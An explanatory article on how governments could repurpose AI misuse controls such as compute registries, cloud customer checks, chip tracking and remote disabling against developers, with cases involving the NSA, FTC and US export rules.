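# Government repurposing of controls on AI misuse: licensing, compute registries, chip tracking and remote disabling

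## What the controls are and what the worry is

Governments repurpose AI misuse controls when they take a rule or device meant to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people and use it for something else, such as punishing a company that has criticized them. The companies most exposed to this are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They depend on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and they get it from a few suppliers that governments have power over.

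In this literature, misuse means deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, treats it as one of three classes of risk, alongside malfunctions and effects on society. Misuse includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one.

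### How a frontier model reaches the public

A developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the developer runs this data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, gradually adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Post-training then uses further examples and feedback to fit the model to particular uses. The developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters against harmful requests, and releases it. In a closed release, customers use the model over the internet without receiving the weights. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

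A closed model needs chips for as long as the public uses it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, reports that most AI compute goes to running finished models, even though training a model takes far more compute than answering any one question. A government that can interrupt the supply of compute can therefore shut down a product already on the market as well as delay the next one.

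A developer depends on several other companies to reach its users. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Sastry and colleagues put its share of the data center market at over 90 percent. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Cloud providers put the chips into data centers and rent them out. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business, and in 2024 most major developers either belonged to one of the three or had a supply partnership with one. Regulators can act at any point in this supply chain. The main regulator in the United States is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on advanced chips.

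Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that buys this much compute cannot quietly move elsewhere if a supplier or regulator restricts its access.

### Why regulators look to compute

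AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and therefore hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest input to govern because chips are physical objects that are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers produce them. Each of these properties helps a government find or stop a terrorist, and works just as well against a company that has broken no law.

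Large AI data centers are hard to hide. One can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, represent computing capacity equal to about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That averages the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s a site, too many for either a secret weapons project or an ordinary developer to hide easily. Location alone does not reveal what the chips are computing, so regulators who want to know must ask the owners for reports, which may contain details that AI companies restrict to a few of their own staff. An official with those reports would know how much a company had invested in its next model and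 from whom it rented computing power.

Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it. This can stop a lawful company's job as well as a bomb-maker's. Nothing in the hardware distinguishes the two, so the person who gives the order has to make that judgment. Sastry and colleagues concede that there is "no mechanism that differentiates 'good AI' from 'bad AI.'"

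Numerical thresholds seem more neutral. Chips have measurable speeds, so a rule can apply only above a stated amount of compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that no publicly known model had then reached. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million, which put it beyond any consumer, university laboratory or start-up. This precision protects the public, but it also means that the rule covers only a handful of companies, and whoever sets the number chooses which ones. As computing capacity grows, a fixed threshold that once covered nobody can come to cover much of an industry without any new decision. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that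 the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The small number of suppliers creates chokepoints, places in a supply chain through which others must pass, so that whoever controls one can shut them out. A regulator with the cooperation of a few firms doesn't need to inspect thousands of buyers, which helps against smugglers. The same scarcity leaves a developer that has fallen out of favor with nowhere else to buy. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and new factories take years to build.

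Compute controls also miss some of the people they are aimed at, while large companies cannot escape them. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one graphics chip and $200. They accept that compute controls cannot reliably reach such small uses. They argue that regulators need to watch developers while a model is still in training, because stolen copies can run on modest hardware that no regulator will find, and rules about how people use a model then come too late for the worst harms. If that argument is right, an anti-misuse control has to act on lawful developers to work at all, and better drafting can reduce their exposure but not remove it.

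### Five controls

Governments have adopted or considered five main kinds of control, and most of them act on compute.

- A compute registry is an official record of who owns or uses large amounts of AI compute. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could check for missing chips.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules make cloud providers identify the customers who rent large amounts of compute, and sometimes report them to the government. They answer a gap in the registry, since most developers rent their chips and a list of owners would not include them.
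- Chip location checks confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, usually by timing its replies to a trusted server. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, examines them as a way to enforce export controls against smuggling.
- Remote disabling would make a chip depend on an operating license, a digitally signed permission that expires. A regulator would renew the permission from time to time, and a chip without a valid one would stop or slow down.
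- Model licensing would require a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Critics including Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard objected in 2023 that such schemes could shut out competitors and centralize power.

These controls are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of twenty hardware-level mechanisms. It rates cloud providers' billing records, which already show who used how many chips and for how long, as usable now, and customer checks as feasible in the near term. Meters inside the chip still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread.

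Location checks may come sooner. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would have chip exporters use inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private that they could do it. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill's text, reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose the method (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

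Remote disabling, the most alarming control on the list, is therefore among the furthest from use. A government that wanted to cut off a developer in 2026 would have to rely on legal orders and the developer's suppliers.

### The regulator as possible abuser

A control strong enough to stop a determined criminal needs the force of the state behind it. The state regulates AI but might also abuse it, since it buys AI for its own armed forces and spies, has political opponents, and quarrels with companies over money and policy. Sastry and colleagues address their proposals to "policymakers", whom they define as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", and much of the worry is about authorities that fall short of that ideal. A registry that lets an honest official trace smuggled chips also lets a vindictive one find out what a critic owns and where a cutoff would hurt. The official may not have to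 carry out the threat, because a company with billions of dollars committed to its next model may give way at the first hint of it.

Every later government inherits a control, so trusting the government that adopts it is not enough. American compute policy has already passed from one administration to another. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. It then declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that Biden's administration had issued that same month. In November 2026 it issued its own rule, which requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that the data center will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

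The record shows that a new government can scrap a control as well as abuse it, which is somewhat reassuring. But BIS kept its power over chip exports throughout, and has generally expanded its use of that power since October 2022. It can also act quickly. The November rule took effect four days after it was announced, with 60 days for public comment to follow. BIS (2026) described the rule in that announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the people who direct a control may work outside the agency that administers it.

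A control built into a chip would be harder to withdraw than a rule. Sastry and colleagues point out that such a mechanism keeps working for the life of the chip, wherever it goes and whoever owns it. They count this as an advantage against smugglers, but it also means that a disabling mechanism could outlast the government that ordered it.

Proponents of compute governance saw the danger early. Sastry and colleagues called compute governance a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. They wrote in 2024 that control over computation was still fairly widely distributed and that centralizing it further would carry serious risks. Their historical examples of what centralized power can do include the suppression of dissent. Before anyone set up an international chip registry, they wanted to know how "corrupt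 or oppressive policymakers" could misuse it. They thought remote disabling could lead to abuse of power and might be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They also had doubts about dividing control of large training runs among several parties, because each party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, warned more bluntly that officials could find new openings for corrupt or power-seeking behavior, and that "some things are better ungoverned." It also invited readers to be suspicious, since several of the full survey's authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such controls would cover. Even so, a warning from people who see promise in the controls is harder to dismiss than one from opponents. The survey does not prescribe any particular policy,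 and its authors differ widely over which controls, if any, would be desirable. They ask that any control a government adopts come with safeguards, suggest five guardrails, and call for more research on the subject. They describe compute governance as "still in its infancy" and say policymakers have little experience of managing its unintended consequences.

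## What counts as repurposing a safety control

A government repurposes a control on AI misuse when it uses the control for any purpose other than the one it adopted the control for. Threatening to apply the control for such a purpose also counts. Repurposing can be legal if the law gives officials enough discretion.

Some repurposing is harmless, such as using a compute registry to forecast electricity demand. The worry is that officials will use a control coercively, to punish a company for what it has said, extract a concession from it, or favor its rival. Outsiders usually have to infer such motives, and officials often have several at once. They may fear a model and also resent its maker. Such cases should be judged by whether the officials would have done the same to a company they liked that posed the same risk.

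Repurposing is also easier to spot when a control's stated purpose is narrow. If a law lets officials restrict chips only to keep terrorists from making biological weapons, using that power in a contract dispute is clearly repurposing. If the law instead allows restrictions for "national security," almost any use fits the stated purpose.

### What repurposing is not

A regulator that fines every company for filing a report one day late is strict, perhaps foolishly, but is still using the rule for its purpose. Neither the cost to the company nor hostility between it and the government proves repurposing, since a company that has insulted officials may also have broken a rule. There is reason to suspect repurposing when the regulator fines a critic for a late report after overlooking late reports from others.

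Function creep is slower and may involve no ill will. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity." Each extension looks like a small step in the same direction, but together they change what kind of system it is without any debate about that change. Officials might start a chip registry to catch smugglers, then use it for tax inspections, and later use it to decide which companies should get government contracts. An essay for the AI Now Institute objects that Koops and others treat creep as an exception, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, people who design a registry should expect later governments to find new uses for it. A control can also be repurposed without any creep, within hours, if one official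 orders it.

Repurposing differs from regulatory capture, in which companies influence the regulator to shape rules in their own favor, usually harming their smaller competitors. The two can occur together, as when an official punishes one developer to please another.

Informal pressure means getting a company to comply without formally using any control. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that AI executives believed the government expected early access to their advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches, though no law required either. Such pressure becomes repurposing when officials threaten to use a control that exists for another purpose. To check for such a threat, one would ask what the company thought would happen if it refused.

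According to the Cairo Review essay, seizing AI developers is the most extreme of a range of measures, and the United States would probably move toward it in stages, if at all. The government would first demand information about models and large computing clusters, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and then tie developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that the government could not settle quickly. A repurposed control might give the government much of what it could demand as an owner without raising those questions, which makes it more tempting than a takeover.

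### Four questions to ask of a measure

Since motives are hard to observe, a practical test has to rely on things that outsiders can sometimes find out.

1. Did officials choose the target for the risk it poses, or for its conduct toward the government? Timing helps here. A restriction that follows a new discovery about a model looks different from one that follows a failed negotiation.
2. Do officials treat like cases alike? If a rival sells a model with the same dangerous abilities and faces no restriction, they owe an explanation.
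3. Can someone outside the agency check the reasons? Officials needn't publish secrets, but a judge or a legislator with a security clearance should be able to examine the evidence.
4. Does meeting the stated concern end the measure? A company that repairs the flaw officials complained of should get its permission back. If they then ask for something unrelated, the flaw was probably a pretext.

No single bad answer is conclusive. An agency short of staff may go after the largest company first, and secrecy may protect a real source. If nobody can check the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials repurposed the control. The evidence of repurposing is strong when the answers together suggest it, for instance when officials single out a critic, exempt its equally risky rival and keep the restriction after the critic has fixed the problem. The test works badly when a government pressures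 a whole industry at once, because the government is then treating like cases alike.

### How commerce creates chokepoints

The theory behind the worry comes from international relations. Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists, asked how states turn global business networks into means of coercion. In their account, networks tend to grow unequal. Newcomers connect to the members who already have the most connections, because they can reach everyone else through them. Before long, most traffic passes through a few hubs, and leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave too.

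Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments across borders. A small group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s because telegrams and telex were slow and insecure. It grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founders wanted efficiency, but Farrell and Newman write that such structures "can be put to quite different purposes by states."

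A state with authority over a hub can obtain the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalize others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Compute registries and customer checks would give a government the first kind of power over AI developers, while remote disabling and model licensing would give it the second.

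A state with a network's hubs in its territory needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit them. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing finance with the internet. The United States and its allies could make financial hubs hand over information and cut off their adversaries. The United States could also compel internet companies to hand over information, but it had no institution that could order them to shut other states out. Before a government adopts controls, AI resembles the internet case. The market has already concentrated chip design, manufacturing and cloud computing in a few firms, and a new control supplies the legal and technical means to use that concentration. Farrell and Newman observe that people sometimes resist such measures at home because they fear that officials will use them against the public as well as foreign adversaries.

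Their theory mostly concerns pressure on foreign states and companies. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as any actor's use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage, which is broad enough to cover a government's use of such a position against its own companies. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* describes sanctions and export measures as weapons that "repurpose the many points of control" in the world's economic infrastructure. In that sense an export control already repurposes a commercial network, and an official who used the control to settle a domestic quarrel would be adding a second repurposing.

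*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a June 2026 essay in Just Security, applies the theory to domestic US policy. It argues that the second Trump administration increasingly organizes government around control of such hubs to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The essay responds to that month's executive order on AI, which sets up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before "trusted partners" get them. The order doesn't specify how the government and developers will choose those partners, so friendly companies could be rewarded with early access and unfriendly ones denied it. The firms that help design the process could also write terms that smaller rivals can't meet.

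The order cites no statute and disclaims any power to compel developers. According to the essay, they would take part anyway because they have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the government to protect their lead. This explanation describes capture at least as much as coercion. The essay appeared in the same month as the order, so its account of who would gain was largely a prediction based on the administration's conduct elsewhere, and it concedes that the order may have no effect.

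### The argument in five premises

Chokepoint theory covers only the first part of the case against anti-misuse controls. The full case depends on five premises, and evidence could count against any of them.

*The controls let officials close chokepoints that the market has created.* This premise would be false if a developer that lost its usual supply could soon find another. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to goods with many suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure. In 2026, advanced AI chips had few suppliers and depended on shared infrastructure. But the theory describes the short to medium term, and new chip designers or more efficient models could weaken the premise while a control is still in force.

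*A government can redirect safety controls to other purposes.* An engineer could prevent this for a particular device by making it treat every user identically, so that an official couldn't use it to stop one company without stopping them all. Misuse of a registry is harder to prevent, because anyone allowed to read it can misuse the information in it.

One clear case would prove that some government would redirect these controls, and no number of well-behaved governments could strictly disprove it. A better version of the premise concerns likelihood, judged by how often officials with a motive and a comparable power have used that power for the wrong purpose. A long record of restraint across hostile administrations would make such misuse look unlikely. In the United States, the obvious places to look for abuse are two 2026 measures against Anthropic: the export-control order on its Fable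 and Mythos models and the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation.

*The controls add to powers the government already has.* A new control changes little if officials can already hurt a developer just as quickly, easily and quietly. Every abuse of an existing power is evidence that governments misuse such powers, but also that they can do so without a registry or remote disabling. Critics of the controls therefore have to show that the new control would make abuse faster, more precise or harder to detect.

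*Safeguards would not reliably stop it.* The best evidence against this premise would be a record of courts or independent bodies reversing misuse before the company gave in. Speed matters as much as the eventual ruling, because a developer that wins in court after a year may already have lost its customers.

The five premises are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They aren't fully independent, though, because a government willing to misuse a control is also more likely to weaken the safeguards around it. This raises the joint probability. Even if all five are true, they establish only that the controls carry a risk of abuse. Whether to build them also depends on how much harm they would prevent.

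### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US government's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says the NSA also asked Google. Reuters' unnamed sources said all three companies complied. They said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether every company had paused.

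The request had an obvious security purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

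The NSA's choice of targets counts in its favor. It approached companies that had told it of alarming progress, and nothing in the reporting ties the request to a dispute with them. It also seems to have treated similar cases alike, at least among the three leading American developers, though Reuters could not establish how widely it meant to apply its proposed rules. But the companies that had to stop were the ones that told the government what they had found, so others may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

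The reasons are much harder to check. The NSA warned the public on December 2 to move to newer encryption, and the companies have good reason not to publish methods that would help attackers. But the agency did not answer Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not determine whether its proposals would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The government could disclose what legal authority it is relying on without revealing those methods. VandeHei reports that the NSA also scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's handling of the encryption problem looks sensible.

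No one has reported what would end the pause, either. Replacing the vulnerable encryption would be a natural stopping point, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing so in their own systems in the first half of 2027. But the NSA's proposals look more permanent. They include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and first access for the NSA to any significant code-breaking result.

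That first look deserves the most suspicion, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Using early notice to repair weaknesses would serve the stated aim, but keeping them secret to spy on others would turn a safeguard into a source of intelligence. No reporting shows that the NSA has kept weaknesses secret for this purpose. On the public evidence, the request is informal pressure with a plausible purpose, but outsiders can't say anything firmer because the legal basis and end date are missing.

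The companies' cooperation doesn't settle whether the pause counts as repurposing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, but a company that depends on official goodwill has reason to agree in public. The joint statement was less supportive, endorsing the view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would carry on. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. These objections concern whether the policy was wise, and don't show that the government acted in bad faith.

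### The FTC's subpoenas over safety incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted more openly. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and said the inquiry began that summer.

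The subpoenas were civil investigative demands, which the government uses to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites a person familiar with the inquiry as saying that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make top executives testify.

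Consumer protection law is a general power that predates frontier AI and is not strictly a control on AI misuse. The more likely danger is function creep, in which an agency that polices false advertising gradually becomes a regulator of AI safety. The request for marketing materials is some evidence against function creep, because checking whether a company's safeguards match what it told customers is ordinary consumer protection work, even when the product is an AI model.

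The FTC does better than the NSA on most of the test. The incidents give it a reason to investigate these two companies, and its spokesperson had said that the investigation also covered other AI developers. It has confirmed the inquiry and named the area of law, and if it sues, it will have to present its evidence to a judge. Only the last question is hard to answer, because an investigator who has not yet alleged a violation hasn't told the company what to fix. An agency can exploit that by prolonging an inquiry so that the legal bills and the executives' lost time become the punishment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Nothing public suggests that the FTC has used delay in this way.

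Judging each measure separately can miss a campaign in which several agencies press one company, each for a defensible reason. Anthropic faced the NSA's request, the FTC's subpoena, the export-control order and the Pentagon's designation in the same year. OpenAI also received the request and the subpoena, so it is hard to read either as a reprisal against Anthropic.

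## Compute registries and customer checks by cloud providers

Compute registries record who owns chips, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks identify who rents them. Neither stops anyone from training or running a model, but both can show a government where a company gets its computing power. A cloud provider can then cut off the company's access if the government orders it to.

### What the records contain

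A full registry would first record the type and number of chips in each shipment from the factory. The buyer would confirm delivery, and the registry would add the new owner and location after each later sale.

The United States came closest to a compute registry with Executive Order 14110. The order made companies report the existence, location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Networking matters because chips must exchange data quickly to train one large model together efficiently.

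A KYC check begins when a customer asks to use a large number of chips. The provider confirms who the customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. If the customer is risky, the provider may commission an intelligence report, as banks sometimes do. The provider then records what the customer uses. Most of this costs little because providers already hold the information for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues sort the information roughly as follows.

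| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Chip types, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by slowing the work |
| Machine activity | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by slowing the work |
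| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider doesn't see it |

Providers' terms generally let them look at a customer's code or data only with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to compel Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also note that privacy laws such as the European Union's protect people's data much more strictly than companies' data. They say this makes things simpler for regulators, but it also means that an AI developer can't rely on those laws to keep its computing records private.

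### What a provider can work out

A provider can learn a good deal without reading any code. It can estimate a customer's total computation from the bill:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. With Nvidia's listed peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips. Few customers rent that many, so a provider can identify the ones worth examining from its invoices alone. But a calculation from invoices gives only an upper limit on the computing a customer did, and the provider can't tell from it whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten smaller ones, or answered questions from the public.

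To tell these apart, the provider can look at how the machines behave. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, sends data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the outside internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on such signals. One used records of more than 3,000 jobs and distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

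Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5 percent of the frontier runs and 5 percent of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and, by mistake, about 50 other jobs. An official who wanted a pretext to investigate a company could use one of these flags.

The power these records confer depends largely on who holds them. Heim and colleagues would often leave them with the provider, which would report to the government only when the law required it or when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An official would then have to ask for a company's records, which would leave evidence of the request. But a developer can get around a single provider's checks by splitting its work among several, much as money launderers break up a deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. To catch this, somebody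 has to combine the providers' records, and can then see all the computing power a developer gets from them. Closing the loophole therefore creates the list that a vindictive official would most like to have. Cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a customer has complied might reduce the problem, but providers can't yet verify the details of a job this way in ordinary use.

### Closing an account

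Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, and providers already do it. Shutting down one model while leaving the customer's others running is harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to tell them apart. An official worried about a single dangerous model could therefore end up stopping the developer's whole business with that provider. That breadth is a defect if the aim is safety, but it helps anyone who wants to frighten the company into a concession.

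Providers can also slow a customer's work or limit its access to chips while an investigation continues. These measures are milder, but a developer competing with rivals might fear a month of slow service nearly as much as a short shutdown, and would find the slowdown harder to prove in public.

A provider can also cut off a customer without a government order. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own. A company cut off this way might never learn whether an official had asked for it. The provider may also have its own motives for cutting off a customer, since Google and Microsoft sell AI products as well as computing power. Heim and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite case, in which a provider with a financial stake in a developer helps it hide a violation.

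Under Executive Order 14110 and the rules proposed to implement it, the government could make cloud providers restrict a foreign customer or an entire foreign jurisdiction only in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It could not make providers stop an American company from training a model. Heim and colleagues favor considering wider powers to halt training or release, tied to developer licenses and with an appeals process. Without such powers, an official who finds a critic's name in the records has to use another law against that critic or rely on the provider to act on an informal request.

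### The American rules up to late 2026

The US first sought to require customer checks by cloud providers out of concern about hackers. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to make the providers identify foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreigners who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have made providers verify all their foreign customers, however little computing they rented. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticized that idea as ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for privacy and American competitiveness. In 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for the AI reporting duty.

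The government has since turned to export controls, which required BIS to change its position. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore go through a third country to use chips it could not legally import.

Congress has considered giving BIS direct power over such rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). As of July 30, the Senate had not voted on its version, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill concerns foreign persons who use controlled items over a network, and lets BIS decide which items, countries and uses to restrict. Its sponsors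 are targeting Chinese AI companies, but Freshfields points out that BIS could regulate far more. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Voluntary reporting avoids placing a new burden on providers, but it also leaves private companies to decide which customers to name to the government.

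In November 2026, BIS issued a licensing rule without waiting for either bill. The rule regulates the chips that go to data centers rather than the rental itself. It covers data centers serving companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. That amounts to a KYC duty, even though Congress has not passed a cloud KYC law. Data centers that already served such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

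The rule also affects American companies. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to that list. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter must file them. The reports should give BIS what is in practice a small registry of advanced chips going to American companies in those five countries. A developer building a data center in Malaysia could lose its exemption because its supplier failed to file a report. Morrison Foerster also says that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements to serve Chinese companies were legal. Officials could use such an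 assertion to pressure a data center operator without having to prove it in court.

### The trouble with 10²⁶

Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost $100 million or more. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same threshold for export controls on the weights of closed models (Faegre Drinker 2025). It also listed helping certain foreign-owned customers train such models as a warning sign for cloud providers. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

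Heim and colleagues expected the threshold to exempt existing models and cover the next, more dangerous generation, but that has not happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models on the same chips. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the models took. A regulator that relied on public estimates might therefore have thought that its rule covered models that were below the threshold.

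The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but it would then cover proportionally cheaper training runs. At Sastry and colleagues' 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $10 million and one of 10²⁴ about $1 million. Many ordinary companies and some university laboratories could afford the smaller run, which would require only about 380 H100s for 90 days. Heim and colleagues call for constant re-evaluation of the threshold, but an agency that can change it at will can also set it just below the amount of computation a particular company uses.

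The November rule instead applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to the restricted companies. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 34 percent of peak speed, those chips would take about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A limit this low would cover a great many lawful users if Congress applied it to Americans.

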